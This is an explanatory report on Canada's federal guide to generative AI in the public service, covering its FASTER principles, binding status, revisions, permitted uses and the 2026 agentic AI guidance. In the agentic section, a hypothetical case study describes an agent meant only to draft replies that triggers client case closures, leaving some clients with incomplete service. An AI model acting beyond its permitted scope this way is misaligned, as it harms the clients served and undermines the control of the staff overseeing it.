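# Canada's federal guide on generative AI and its FASTER principles

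## What is the guide, whom does it bind, and how has it changed since 2023?

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* gives the federal public service general advice on tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), which sets management rules for the rest of the government, issued it in September 2023 and released a second version in February 2024. The guide applies to federal departments and agencies and their employees. It covers both an employee who has a chatbot tidy up an email and an institution that provides a chatbot to its staff or the public. The guide centres on six principles, abbreviated as FASTER: fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant.

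TBS takes its definition of AI from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making (the directive), a binding instrument in force since 2019. The directive defines AI as information technology that performs tasks that would ordinarily require "biological brainpower", such as making sense of speech or solving problems. TBS defines generative AI as AI that produces content, such as text, audio, code, video or images, in response to a prompt, which is typically a short written instruction. Its examples include language models (ChatGPT, Copilot, LLaMA), code generators such as GitHub Copilot, and image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney. TBS explains that developers train a model on large volumes of data, often from the Internet, and that the model produces content that is statistically likely given the prompt, for example by predicting the next word in a sentence.

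The two steps are easy to confuse. The trade outlet Global Government Forum's article *Canadian public servants issued guidelines for using generative AI* used the "brainpower" wording to define generative AI itself. That wording covers a much wider class of systems, including many that sort or score cases without generating text.

### A guide among policies and directives

The office of the Chief Information Officer of Canada, part of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), wrote the guide. The Treasury Board is a committee of Cabinet that dates from 1867 and is the only one enshrined in legislation, according to the TBS briefing book *Secretary Transition* (2024). Its chair, the President of the Treasury Board, is a minister who also oversees TBS. Under the Directive on Service and Digital (TBS, 2025), the Treasury Board has delegated to the Chief Information Officer the power to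 issue supporting instruments, including standards and mandatory procedures. The Chief Information Officer could therefore have issued rules on generative AI instead of a guide.

What the choice means in practice follows from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Foundation Framework for Treasury Board Policies*, which ranks the instruments:

- A policy tells deputy heads, the officials who run departments, what they have to achieve. It is mandatory.
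- A directive obliges departments to take or avoid specific action. It is mandatory.
- A standard sets out operational or technical measures in more detail. It is mandatory.
- A guideline gives advice or explanation. It is voluntary.
- Tools, such as handbooks and recognised best practices, are voluntary.

Deputy heads must monitor how their departments apply the mandatory instruments, correct non-compliance and report on it to TBS. They have no such duties for guidelines or tools. When TBS decides whether to make an instrument mandatory, it considers, among other things, whether inconsistency across government could create inequities, inefficiencies or risks that would defeat the purpose.

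"Guide" is not one of the five labels, but this one almost certainly belongs with the guidelines. The Government of Canada's *Strategic plans, policies, standards and guidelines related to government digital services* lists it under "Guidelines and guides", separately from the policies and directives. *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* (Macdonald, 2025), a slide deck by the TBS director for responsible data and AI, calls the directive a "mandatory policy instrument" and describes the guide as guidance to assist employees and departments. According to Global Government Forum, Anita Anand, President of the Treasury Board when the guide came out, said that there were no penalties for violating it but that employees kept all their existing legal obligations "regardless of these guidelines". A breach that also broke a law such as the Privacy Act could still bring a penalty.

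### "Should", "must" and the rules behind them

The guide is not itself binding, but parts of it describe duties that bind everyone it addresses. The wording only partly shows which parts those are.

"Must" appears about fifteen times in the second version and "should" more than twenty. Institutions "should" explore uses of generative AI, experiment with low-risk uses first and align with the FASTER principles. The long lists of best practices mostly use bare instructions instead ("Don't", "Review", "Consider").

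Most of the guide's "must" statements restate duties from other laws and policies. Public servants must not enter personal information into publicly available online tools, because the supplier might store a copy, which TBS treats as an unlawful disclosure. An employee who did so would be answerable under the Privacy Act. Institutions must meet the directive's requirements when they use a generative system to make or inform an administrative decision, meaning an official decision that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. They must keep and dispose of documents about their AI systems as the Access to Information Act and the Library and Archives of Canada Act require. Under the Directive on Service and Digital, employees must document activities and decisions "of business value".

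A few of the guide's "musts" are not tied to a named law or policy. Institutions must be cautious and evaluate the risks before they start using the tools, and they must consider the climate impact of generative AI. Although these are worded as requirements, the guide is voluntary, and nothing in the Treasury Board's ranking makes them enforceable.

The guide also uses "should" for a mandatory requirement. One answer in its question-and-answer section states that employees considering the tools for administrative decisions "should comply" with the directive's documentation requirements, which are mandatory, while another answer on the same page uses "must comply". Among the best practices, the instructions to comply with the directive and to watermark AI-generated content have the same grammatical form, though only the first is backed by a binding rule. A public servant who wants to know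 whether a line is optional will learn more from looking for an accompanying statute, policy or directive than from the verb. Catherine Luelo (2023), then Chief Information Officer of Canada, named the main ones in her presentation *Guide on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*: the directive where it applies, the Privacy Act, the Policy on Government Security and the Policy on Service and Digital.

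### What institutions and managers have to do

The second version has a separate section on institutions' responsibilities. They should evaluate generative AI for its potential to help employees, "not replace them". TBS expects them to make training available, help staff get better at spotting biased or inaccurate content, and provide secure tools that meet government privacy and security requirements. They should also allow access to online tools, which a cautious department might prefer to block, within the existing rules on acceptable use of government networks and devices. Institutions also have to monitor the effects of tools in use, ask employees what they need, and consult end-users, client groups and bargaining agents (the public service unions) before high-risk deployments.

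TBS says managers need to understand what the tools can and cannot do, and should have realistic expectations about how much more productive the tools will make their staff.

TBS called the guide "overarching guidance to build from" in the preliminary text, and in the second version it asks institutions to develop their own guidance that aligns with the guide and fits their context. Deputy heads have authority over their departments' people and resources, so a department can presumably turn a "should" from TBS into an internal rule. Public servants in different departments may therefore face different rules on the same tool. On at least one matter, what to record about their use of AI, TBS tells employees to check with their institution's chief information officer or chief data officer for local instructions.

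The generative AI guide did not specify who in a department should lead on AI. The Government of Canada's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities*, which TBS (2026) published on 19 January 2026, assigns that role to the chief data officer or, in departments without one, to whoever manages data governance. It does so because most AI uses or generates a lot of data, which must be governed. Departmental chief information officers remain responsible under the Directive on Service and Digital for managing technology, information and data, so the two roles overlap.

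This newer guide covers all AI, not just generative AI, and is mostly about management. It says departments should write their own AI strategies, check that AI is the right tool before implementing it, and hold off investing until they have people who can understand and maintain the project. In the meantime, TBS suggests that they build skills and experiment with free and low-cost products, including online generative AI tools, according to risk. Before adopting any AI, they should familiarise themselves with the directive and the generative AI guide. Unlike the generative AI guide, this document was issued by the Chief Information Officer under a named section of the Policy on Service and Digital, but it still sets out "recommended functions and responsibilities".

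### From the preliminary text to the second version

The drafters of the first version were consulting web sources in May 2023, about six months after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT. In research by Global Government Forum, more than 10% of Canadian public servants said they had already used such tools at work. The cover of the official PDF, TBS's *Guide on the use of Generative AI* (2023), is dated 4 September 2023. Luelo (2023) announced the guide on 6 September in *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence (AI)*, a message to departmental chief information, data and security officers, and described it as preliminary guidance that TBS intended to keep developing.

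Jennifer Carr, president of the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union whose members include government computer experts, objected to both the speed and the substance. She told Global Government Forum that TBS had not properly consulted the union, and that the guide amounted to telling people to "be careful", a term she called very subjective. She wanted strict rules with "go and no-go zones".

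The timeline in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence (AI)* dates the second version to 20 February 2024. This time TBS had sought comments from academics, industry and bargaining agents, and had worked through questions from federal institutions. The timeline lists fuller definitions of the FASTER principles, new sections on institutional responsibilities and documentation, and additional questions and answers. Comparing the two texts also shows smaller changes, several of which make the advice firmer.

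| Matter | Preliminary text (September 2023) | Second version (February 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, in the privacy section | "Should not" go into a tool without a supplier contract that covers its use and protection | "Must not" go into publicly available online tools; may go into government-managed tools with the right controls |
| Generative AI for protected or sensitive information | Consult the chief security officer | Get the chief security officer's approval |
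| Whom to engage before public deployment or use in service delivery | Lawyers, privacy and security experts, the Chief Information Officer's office at TBS | The same, plus bargaining agents, advisory groups and clients |
| Testing by institutions that deploy a tool | Regular tests against performance targets | Regular tests for harm and misuse; for public systems, also simulated attacks |
| Questions and answers | Five | Ten |

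The five new answers deal with checking for copyright problems, telling people about AI use, keeping records, choosing an email address for registration, and writing prompts. Carr got part of what she had asked for. The line on personal information is now a prohibition, and the guide lists unions among those to consult. Most of the rest is still advice to be careful, though it is more detailed.

A PDF by TBS, *Guide on the use of generative AI* (2024), can mislead people citing the guide. It has a new catalogue number and a publication date of 12 February 2024, eight days before the second version, but its text is the preliminary one. It still offers "preliminary guidance", gives Bing Chat as an example, and has no section on institutional responsibilities. The second version is on the canada.ca web page.

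### How current is the text?

That page shows a modification date of 12 August 2026, but the change must have been small. The text is still labelled as the second version. Its example of outdated training data is ChatGPT-3.5, which has data up to early 2022 and which OpenAI replaced long ago. It also refers readers to the Procedures for Publishing, which the Treasury Board withdrew on 27 March 2025 and replaced with TBS's *Directive on the Management of Communications and Federal Identity* (2025).

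TBS had promised regular updates, and in October 2025 Macdonald described a "2025 update" as ongoing, but no third version seems to have followed. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government* (2026), the landing page for federal AI guidance, mentions none as of 2 October 2026. TBS has published companion documents instead. An earlier version of the page lists a notice on configuring Microsoft Copilot for Work, another that makes the government's GCtranslate application the default for AI-assisted translation, and direction on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks and acts on other systems. These documents keep the advice current, but public servants now have to read several of them to get all of it.

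The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) is rewriting the Policy on Service and Digital, the source of several of the guide's firmer lines, so more change is likely. TBS already warns readers of its *Guideline on Service and Digital* that references may not match the latest instruments, and the same warning would suit the generative AI guide. The head of the office in charge, Chief Information Officer Dominic Rochon, left TBS for a national security post in March 2026, as Global Government Forum reported in *Canadian public service leaders reshuffled by PM Mark Carney* (2026).

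The guide may not stay with TBS. On 3 September 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a new organisation, Digital Transformation Canada, under Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google. According to the announcement, *Prime Minister Carney launches Digital Transformation Canada* (2026), it will combine Shared Services Canada, the federal IT department, with the Canadian Digital Service and "selected functions" from TBS and the procurement department. Carney's office did not specify which TBS functions would move and did not mention the guide.

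Outside accounts differ on whether policy work will move to the agency. The Logic, a business news outlet, described the incoming teams as ones that had run applications and virtual services, which would leave policy advice where it is. The newsletter Governance Matters (2026), in *Implementing AI in Government*, took the government to be centralising the core digital functions, including both "policy and money". The Canadian Press, in *New federal 'digital transformation' chief says he took the job for $1* (2026), described the agency's task in November as driving the adoption of AI and other technologies across the public service, which is close to the guide's subject. No public document has yet transferred the guide. The directive would be awkward to transfer because its authority comes from the Treasury Board, whereas the voluntary guide could change owners with very little formality.

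## What does each of the FASTER principles ask for?

The second version of the guide defines each FASTER principle in a line or two. Most of the practical detail comes later, under seven areas of risk: protection of information, bias, quality, public servants' autonomy, legal risks, telling humans from machines, and environmental impacts. Each area has a list of practices for everyone who uses generative AI, and all but one also have a list for institutions deploying a tool. The guide does not assign the areas to particular principles, though most of them clearly belong with one.

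The principles are not listed in order of importance. French-speaking employees learn them as PRETES, which puts relevance first and security last. The Government of Canada's one-page summary, *L’intelligence artificielle (IA) générative dans votre travail au quotidien*, uses this acronym.

Five of the six definitions are longer than in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text.

| Principle | In the definition since 2023 | Added in February 2024 |
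|---|---|---|
| Fair | Content does not include or amplify biases, and complies with human rights, accessibility and fairness obligations | Engage with affected stakeholders before deployment |
| Accountable | Take responsibility for generated content, including that it is accurate, legal, ethical and within the tool's terms of use | Take responsibility for the impacts of use; set up monitoring and oversight |
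| Secure | Tools and infrastructure suit the security classification of the information; privacy is protected | Assess and manage cyber security risks and robustness when deploying a system |
| Transparent | Identify AI-generated content; tell users they are dealing with an AI tool; document and be able to explain decisions the tool supports | When deploying, provide information on institutional policies, appropriate use, training data and the model |
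| Educated | Learn the tools' strengths, limits and responsible use; learn to write effective prompts and spot weak outputs | Nothing |
| Relevant | Use supports user and organizational needs and better outcomes for clients; the tool suits the task | Consider environmental impacts when choosing to use a tool |

Most of the additions apply to institutions that deploy tools rather than to employees who use them. The language has also become firmer for AI help applications. TBS says institutions "should" align with the principles, but in a February blog post on designing these applications, the Government of Canada (2026) told teams that every such application "must" align with the guide.

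### Fair

TBS traces most bias in generated content to the training data. Much of this data comes from the Internet, so it tends to reflect historical biases and to leave out views that are rare or that emerged after the model was trained. Developers' filtering of the data can make the bias worse, and so can a badly framed prompt. TBS also warns that if many people rely on the same tools, the range of ideas and language in circulation could narrow over time.

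Employees should check output for stereotypes and word their prompts so that the answer covers more than one perspective. They should also learn about bias and discrimination so that they can recognise them when reviewing output.

Institutions deploying a tool have more to do, starting at the planning stage with GBA Plus, the government's method for working out how a policy or service affects different groups of people. They should then test the data, the model and the outputs for bias before launch and at intervals afterwards. In 2023 TBS told them to consult diversity experts. It now also wants them to consult the people a tool would directly affect, during design and when they evaluate or audit it. An institution that cannot manage the risk of biased outputs should not deploy the tool, which is one of the guide's few outright prohibitions. TBS also suggests that institutions vary the gender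 of their virtual assistants.

A department that built its own system can realistically test "the data, model and outputs", but one that licenses a commercial chatbot can probably test only the outputs.

### Accountable

TBS warns that a model can produce a credible answer that is inaccurate or cites sources that do not exist, which is the main risk here. It also warns that the government could be liable if a chatbot on a departmental website misinforms someone. Employees should never treat output as authoritative. They should check it against trusted sources or have a colleague with expertise review it, an option added in the second version. They shouldn't use output if they can't confirm its quality. They are also responsible for whether the content infringes copyright.

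Adding "impacts" widens the principle. A chatbot could give accurate answers and still leave some clients worse off, for example because they can no longer reach a person. Under the 2023 definition, an institution was responsible only for what the chatbot produced.

TBS also added detail on monitoring. When a system misses its performance targets, institutions should now document the problem, pause the deployment and update the tool. Before launch, they should test performance across a variety of uses and check quality in both English and French. TBS recommends grounding, which means setting up a model to answer only from material that the institution supplies and controls.

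### Secure

Some suppliers inspect what users type or train their models on it. The data may also be stored on servers outside the government's control, where the supplier could keep it longer than necessary or lose it in a breach. The firmest rule for employees is not to enter personal information into public tools. They should also find out how a tool uses their input, opt out of training on their prompts where they can, and choose a tool suited to the information's security classification.

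They should also avoid sending outside tools any query that could undermine public trust if disclosed. This rule is broader than confidentiality, because a query that contains nothing secret can still embarrass the department that sent it.

The 2024 addition on cyber security shifts the focus from the information employees enter to attacks on the system itself. Institutions should test publicly available tools through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break in, or red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. They should also have a response plan for security incidents that fits the government-wide one. TBS recommends that officials formally assess and accept the risk before approving a deployment. The 2023 text already included independent audits. TBS also refers institutions to guidelines on secure AI from Britain's National Cyber Security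 Centre and the US National Security Agency.

### Transparent

A client may mistake a chatbot for a person or an official for a chatbot, so employees should tell the public when and how they are using AI, including when an AI tool generated a message addressed to someone. Institutions should publish a plain-language description of each system that explains why they use it and how they checked its quality. In 2023 TBS asked institutions to "consider" offering a way to communicate that isn't automated, but it now tells them to offer one.

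The new part of the definition, on training data and the model, is the hardest to satisfy. TBS concedes that training data is difficult to access and assess, partly because many tools are proprietary. It still wants employees to "strive to understand" where the data came from, what it includes and how the developer selected it, and institutions to publish the data's source and how the model was developed. In the section on legal risks, TBS adds that institutions should verify that the data was obtained legally and document the copyright owner's authorization.

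A department that trains a model on its own documents can do all of this. One that licenses a commercial model depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose, and an employee with a chatbot account can find out very little. TBS doesn't say what to do when a supplier won't disclose the information. The most reasonable reading is that institutions should ask, publish the answers they get, and count a refusal against the product when assessing its risks.

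Some of this information may reach the public through the federal AI Register, which lists where and how the government uses AI. The President of the Treasury Board, Shafqat Ali, published the first edition on 28 November 2025, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). Under the Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the register is supposed to include how each model was trained and how institutions identify and reduce bias. A second edition is due by the end of 2026, and the Secretariat reported "substantial progress" in June. Departments will still only be able to enter what their suppliers have told them.

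### Educated

TBS left only this definition unchanged, but it added to the supporting advice. A new answer on prompts recommends giving the tool background information, specifying the audience, length and tone, and including a few examples of the desired result. The Canada School of Public Service, the government's training body, offers courses on using generative AI and writing inclusive prompts.

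The principle addresses the risk of overreliance, which TBS says can happen in two ways. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Confirmation bias can arise when a user writes an assumption into the prompt, because the tool is likely to repeat it in its answer. TBS warns that, over time, employees could think less critically and lose the skills they rely on the tool for. In the second version of the guide, TBS made these claims slightly more cautious by changing several instances of "can" to "could".

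Its remedies are all for individuals. Employees should form their own views before asking a tool for ideas, use neutral wording, and review the output even when a system has been reliable. They should not "outsource a skill" that they don't understand or possess. This presumably means that someone with the skill has to check the result. Taken literally, it would stop an employee who reads no French from using a tool to translate into French, although TBS lists translation among the everyday uses.

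This is also the only risk area with no list for institutions deploying a tool, which looks like a gap. The guide relies heavily on human review to catch errors and bias, and automation bias is a reason to expect that review to get worse as the tools improve. To counter this, an institution could, for instance, plant known errors and see whether reviewers find them. TBS suggests no such measure here, though its later advice on agentic AI comes closer.

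### Relevant

Under the "Relevant" principle, TBS first reminds employees that AI isn't the best choice in every situation and tells them to use it only when it serves the objectives of their program.

Environmental impact was already a risk area in 2023, but it was not part of the definition. The Government of Canada has since added the water that data centres use for cooling and electricity generation to its description, alongside the greenhouse gas emissions from training and running AI systems and manufacturing the hardware.

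Institutions deploying a tool should do an environmental impact assessment when they propose to develop or buy it, ask whether the supplier has targets for reducing emissions, and estimate the system's carbon footprint before training or production. They should also favour developers that report their environmental impacts clearly. A large buyer can use that preference to push suppliers to disclose information, and TBS could have done the same for training data.

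Individual users have much less influence. TBS tells them to use tools hosted in "net-zero or carbon-neutral" data centres, whereas the first version said "zero-emission". The new standard is easier to meet because operators can usually do so by offsetting emissions. But employees who use whichever assistant their department has licensed have no say in where it runs. They can, however, follow the advice to skip the tool when a task doesn't need it.

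### Telling people about AI use

Disclosure is where the principles most often affect ordinary work. The first version told employees to indicate that they had used generative AI but gave no wording. The Government of Canada now sets a minimum, which is to name the system and its version. Employees may also want to state why they used it and how far they reviewed or changed the output. How much to include depends on the audience, the format and the share of the final product that came from the tool. The guide has worked examples:

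| Use | Suggested notice |
|---|---|
| Summary emailed to a director before a meeting | A line at the bottom naming the tool and confirming that the employee checked the content for accuracy |
| Presentation | A note on a slide naming the tool and what it did, such as organizing the slides, generating images and suggesting next steps |
| Article summaries in a newsletter on a shared site | The tool, how much of the final summary came from it, and the steps taken to check that the content is accurate, current, unbiased and non-partisan |
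| Public chatbot | An up-front notice that clients aren't dealing with a human, how to use the tool, what responses to expect, and a reminder not to enter personal or sensitive information |

For a research paper, employees should follow the journal's own rules.

None of these suggested notices mentions the version, even though it is part of the minimum. One of the government's own disclosures seems to leave it out too. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet, used generative AI for the section on AI in its July 2025 annual report on the public service. According to The Hill Times' *From chatbots to translation*, the office disclosed that a generative AI tool approved for public servants had helped with plain language and with brainstorming the narrative, and that people had reviewed and edited the result. The wording quoted there covers the optional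 items, purpose and review, but omits the tool's name and version, which TBS treats as essential.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) has done somewhat better. A notice in its one-page summary of the guide, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your daily work*, states that Copilot was used in the editing but gives no version. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* has the fullest account. It names Microsoft Copilot and the AI features in Microsoft Teams, also without versions, and lists what they were used for, including transcribing discussions, grouping comments, summarizing research and drafting reports. The strategy team removed the names of people and organizations first, had analysts review the products, and estimated that the tools had saved about three weeks of work.

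This is probably because suppliers update assistants like Copilot often, and an employee may have no easy way to tell which model produced a given answer. For most readers, knowing what the tool did and who checked it is more useful than a version number. But the number could matter if someone later has to trace an error.

Employees also have to tell their managers when they use generative AI, but the guide is inconsistent about which uses they must report. In one answer, TBS tells them to report every use in their work. In another, it limits this to "any substantive use", and for public communications it asks them to tell the public about "significant" use. It defines neither term. If employees had to report every use, they would have to report using a chatbot to write an invitation to a team-building event, which TBS gives as an example of a low-risk use. "Substantive" is the more workable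 threshold, and it would help if departments defined it in their own guidance.

TBS does not seem to have published a separate document on disclosure. The Government of Canada's landing page for responsible AI lists how to "disclose AI use" among the topics of its generative AI guidance, but the answers in the guide appear to be the main source.

### Keeping records

Telling people about AI use and keeping a record of it are separate duties. Employees need to keep a record only if the activity has business value. TBS gives three examples of what to document: a decision to develop or deploy a tool, the steps taken to ensure that its outputs are appropriate and accurate, and any use that triggers the directive.

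Drafting emails, brainstorming, translating, making images for a presentation and getting help with code are more likely to produce "transitory" information, which is useful only for a short time. Employees may not need to document these uses, though TBS still wants their manager to know about substantive ones. Work with the same tool can also produce information of business value, such as a record of how a team tested a chatbot before launch.

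TBS tells employees to register for AI tools with a work email address, partly because this helps ensure that records of decisions end up in the department's own repositories.

### What agentic AI adds

FASTER was written for tools that produce content. In May 2026 TBS extended it to AI that acts, in the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. The six principles still apply, and two more join them: bounded autonomy and recoverability. TBS explains the range of these systems by describing four ways to schedule a meeting:

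- Level 1, assistive: the software suggests times, and a person chooses one and sends the invitations.
- Level 2, semi-autonomous: the system proposes a time and drafts an invitation for approval.
- Level 3, high autonomy: told to set up a meeting with certain people next week, the system does so using permissions the user has delegated, logs its actions and notifies the user.
- Level 4, adaptive autonomy: the system watches for changes in people's availability, reschedules within set limits and refers exceptions to a person.

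At the first two levels, a person approves the invitation before it goes out, so content review under FASTER still works. From level 3 onward, the system acts before anyone checks the invitation.

Bounded autonomy is meant to prevent harm by setting explicit limits on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. Users should see a label such as "draft only" or "read only", with a short list of what the agent can and cannot do. Each agent needs a designated owner, who is also accountable for any other agents it uses. If the owner leaves the job, the department should pause, reassign or deactivate the agent unless someone else explicitly takes it over.

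Recoverability means limiting the damage when prevention fails. People must be able to pause or stop an agent and quickly return it to a safe state, and the agent's actions should be recorded in a log it cannot change. If an action can't be fully undone, TBS recommends previews, human approval, and a legal review of whether to use an agent at all. Any action that changes something, such as sending, publishing or spending, should need a person's confirmation unless its expected impact is low and it is trivially reversible. That exception would probably cover a meeting invitation but not a benefit payment.

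TBS also addresses the weakness of human review more directly. Departments should plan for fatigue among people who approve an agent's work all day, watch for teams that start to treat its rankings as decisions, and occasionally have experts do the task by hand and compare the results.

One of the two case studies shows why both new principles are necessary. An agent drafts replies to clients and routes their cases. Its designers intended it only to draft, but the ticketing system automatically marks a case as resolved after certain reply and routing actions. During a surge in demand, the agent starts triggering closures, and some clients get incomplete service. In the responsible version, the agent runs in draft-only mode, pauses itself and alerts the team if it attempts a closure, and comes with a stop button and a tested procedure for reopening cases. Some cases still close in this version,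 which TBS presents as a success, even though the agent supposedly could not change their status. Clients get complete service because employees notice quickly and can reopen the cases.

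## What may public servants use generative AI for, and what are they told to avoid?

In the second version of the federal guide, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells institutions that the risk of using generative AI depends on what they use it for and what precautions they take. It gives two examples of low-risk uses and two of high-risk uses.

Low-risk uses:

- emailing colleagues an invitation to a team-building event
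- polishing a draft that other people will still review and approve

Higher-risk uses:

- deploying a chatbot for the public
- generating a summary of client information

A clumsy invitation does little harm, and later reviewers can catch mistakes in the draft. A public chatbot answers clients before any official has seen the answer. A client summary that leaves something out can change how an officer sees the case, and therefore what the client gets. This risk is less obvious because the summary looks like routine office work and the client may never read it.

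TBS advises institutions to experiment with low-risk uses first. In the 2023 text, TBS gave no such examples and only told institutions to restrict the tools to cases where they could manage the risks. Most office work falls between the examples, and TBS covers some of it in the guide's question-and-answer section.

### Task by task

| Task | TBS's answer | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Emails and briefing notes | Yes, depending on the context | Keep sensitive information out unless the tool is suitable for it; make sure the content is accurate, non-partisan, unbiased and within intellectual property law; tell management |
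| Public communications, such as web and social media posts | Use caution | The same checks on content; get permission to use other people's material; tell the public about significant use |
| Programming | Yes | Consider the security classification of the code; avoid breaching open-source licences |
| Policy development | Yes | Validate anything used as evidence; don't use the tools to recommend, make or interpret policy |
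| Assessments, recommendations or decisions about clients | Use caution | Comply with the directive |

TBS treats emails and briefing notes the same way, though the stakes are very different. A briefing note is close to the low-risk example of a draft if three managers will review it, but not if it goes straight to a deputy minister an hour before a meeting.

The condition on licences matters because code generators learn partly from public code, whose authors often attach terms, such as crediting them or releasing any derived software under the same licence. A tool can reproduce a passage of that code without its licence, and a department that uses it could breach the terms without noticing. TBS suggests either running software that looks for matches in public code repositories or limiting the AI to tasks like debugging and explaining code. The second option is safer, but it excludes most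 of what coding tools are now useful for.

On policy work, TBS allows officials to brainstorm with generative AI but wants them to make their own value judgments, in consultation with the people concerned. They should be open about any significant use of AI in research or stakeholder engagement. They should also keep their prompts free of anything that could create legal or reputational risks for the government. A prompt about an unannounced policy could create such risks even if it contained no personal information.

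### The one-page summary

Busy employees are more likely to read the one-page summary, which TBS first produced in September 2024. Its web version, the Government of Canada's *Generative AI in your daily work*, permits a wide range of tasks: drafting speaking notes and meeting minutes, editing for plain language, translating internal documents in draft, finding sources, summarizing transcripts, writing code and making images for presentations. It also has a list of things employees cannot use the tools for:

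- inappropriate, harmful, illegal or unethical information
- legal and policy advice
- fact-checking
- the sole source of information for important business decisions
- images of people
- material that deceives people or spreads misinformation
- client cases, on public tools

Some of these limits go further than the guide. The guide does not mention images of people, and TBS gives no reason for the summary's ban on them. TBS probably added it because image generators tend to reproduce stereotypes and a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist can mislead. The ban on client cases applies only to public tools, so it does not rule out government-managed ones.

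The summary's list of "don'ts" also tells employees not to look for ways around a tool's safety rules, pass off AI content as their own work, or delegate tasks that a person should do. It also tells them to avoid using the tools for tasks that research shows they do badly, such as arithmetic and anything involving nuanced or emotional language. The warning about arithmetic is out of date, since current models are far better at mathematics than those of 2024.

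The summary leaves out some important steps. For example, employees need the chief security officer's approval to use generative AI for protected information.

### Personal information

The Privacy Act defines personal information as recorded information about an identifiable individual. Employees must not enter it into publicly available tools, because TBS treats doing so as an unlawful disclosure, presumably even if nobody at the supplier reads it. They may enter it into a tool that the government controls or configures if the right privacy and security controls are in place. They then have the same duties as with any other government system.

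The 2023 test depended on whether a contract with the supplier covered how the information would be used and protected, and few employees would know that. In its best practices, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also told employees to keep personal information out of any tool the government didn't manage. This left it unclear what they should do with a tool that was under contract but not managed by the government.

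The current test is easier to apply, because most people can tell whether a tool was provided by their employer or is a website open to anyone. Contracts still matter, since a government-managed tool may run on a company's servers, but checking them is mainly the institution's job.

Generative AI can also create personal information. If a tool assigns a risk level to someone's application or summarizes a request for benefits, the institution must protect the result like any other personal record. The 2023 version described some consequences that the second version omits. Institutions must keep personal information used in a decision for at least two years, so that the person has time to see and correct it. Passing an AI-generated summary to another program for an unrelated benefit could be a privacy breach.

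Before an institution buys, develops or deploys a tool, its privacy officials have to decide whether the tool needs a Privacy Impact Assessment, a formal review of the privacy risks. TBS recommends removing identifying details from data, or using synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), when developing and testing tools.

### Protected and classified information

The federal government calls information "protected" if its release could harm a person or an organization, and "classified" if its release could harm the national interest. Protected information has three levels, A to C, and much of what departments hold about clients is protected.

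Even a government-managed tool has to suit the security level of the information. One that is secure enough for ordinary emails may not be for medical files. Before using any system for sensitive or proprietary information, employees should ask their legal, security and privacy colleagues to review the supplier's terms of use and privacy policy.

### Copyright

A model can produce text or images that are identical or very similar to a protected work. TBS tells employees to check for this by searching the Internet and comparing the output with published material. They should credit the source where appropriate or remove the problematic part. If the output will be public, they must be "extremely vigilant" and may want legal advice.

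An Internet search is a reasonable way to find copied sentences, but it is much less likely to find a close paraphrase, a passage from a book that isn't online, or an image that resembles an illustrator's work. TBS's advice on avoiding the problem is probably more useful. It is to have the tool edit the employee's own writing instead of generating new text, and to use a stock image instead of an AI-generated one.

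TBS also warns that it is unclear who owns content created with generative AI. Employees who plan to publish such content should consult the officials responsible for Crown copyright, the government's copyright in its own works.

### When accuracy matters

TBS tells employees not to use generative AI "when factual accuracy or data integrity is needed". Taken literally, this would rule out using it for briefing notes, summaries for a director and almost everything a department publishes, but TBS allows all of these uses if the content is accurate. The contradiction dates from 2023, and TBS kept the instruction word for word in the second version.

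The most sensible reading is that employees may use the tools to draft factual content but may not rely on them for its accuracy. This fits the rest of the advice, including the ban on using the tools to check facts and the instruction not to use content that employees can't verify. It also fits TBS's suggestion to paste source material into the prompt and ask for an executive summary, since the employee can check the summary against the source.

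An employee can check each statement in a summary against the original, but will only notice an important omission by reading the whole original. For a long document, that could use up much of the time the tool saved. TBS would do better to tell employees not to use unverified output where accuracy matters.

### Recommending policy and drafting options

TBS bars employees from using generative AI to "recommend, make or interpret policy", and the summary bars using it for policy advice. But in its May 2026 guide on agentic AI, the Government of Canada lists one opportunity as using an agent to gather public sources and internal guidance "to draft policy options". Public servants would still make the final decisions.

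The two can be reconciled in principle. Officials commonly set out several options and then recommend one, so an agent could draft the options without making the recommendation. In practice, the two tasks are hard to separate, because whoever drafts the options decides which ones to leave out and how attractive each one looks, and an agent that draws on internal guidance has to interpret it. Drafting a full set of options also goes well beyond the brainstorming that TBS allows in the generative AI guide.

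The ban on interpreting policy is also hard to reconcile with internal tools at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada that help employees access guidance, because an assistant that answers a question about a rule will usually have to interpret it. TBS could resolve this by limiting the ban to authoritative interpretations and requiring officials to add their own options before they see the agent's. Until it does, the generative AI guide's wording is safer to follow.

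### Which tools can employees use?

The most widely known approved tool is Microsoft Copilot for Work, a chatbot that runs in a web browser. Shared Services Canada bought it as part of the government's Microsoft licence, and each institution chooses whether to offer it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Microsoft Copilot for Work (Web Browser Chat Based Application) Policy Implementation Notice* (2025) requires institutions to turn on Microsoft's enterprise data protection and have employees sign in with government accounts.

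Employees may use Copilot for Work only with unclassified information. The notice rules out protected information, which includes most client files. An employee who had read only the generative AI guide might conclude that a tool configured by the government could take those files. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat says it may audit which institutions enable Copilot, but it doesn't mention auditing what employees do with it.

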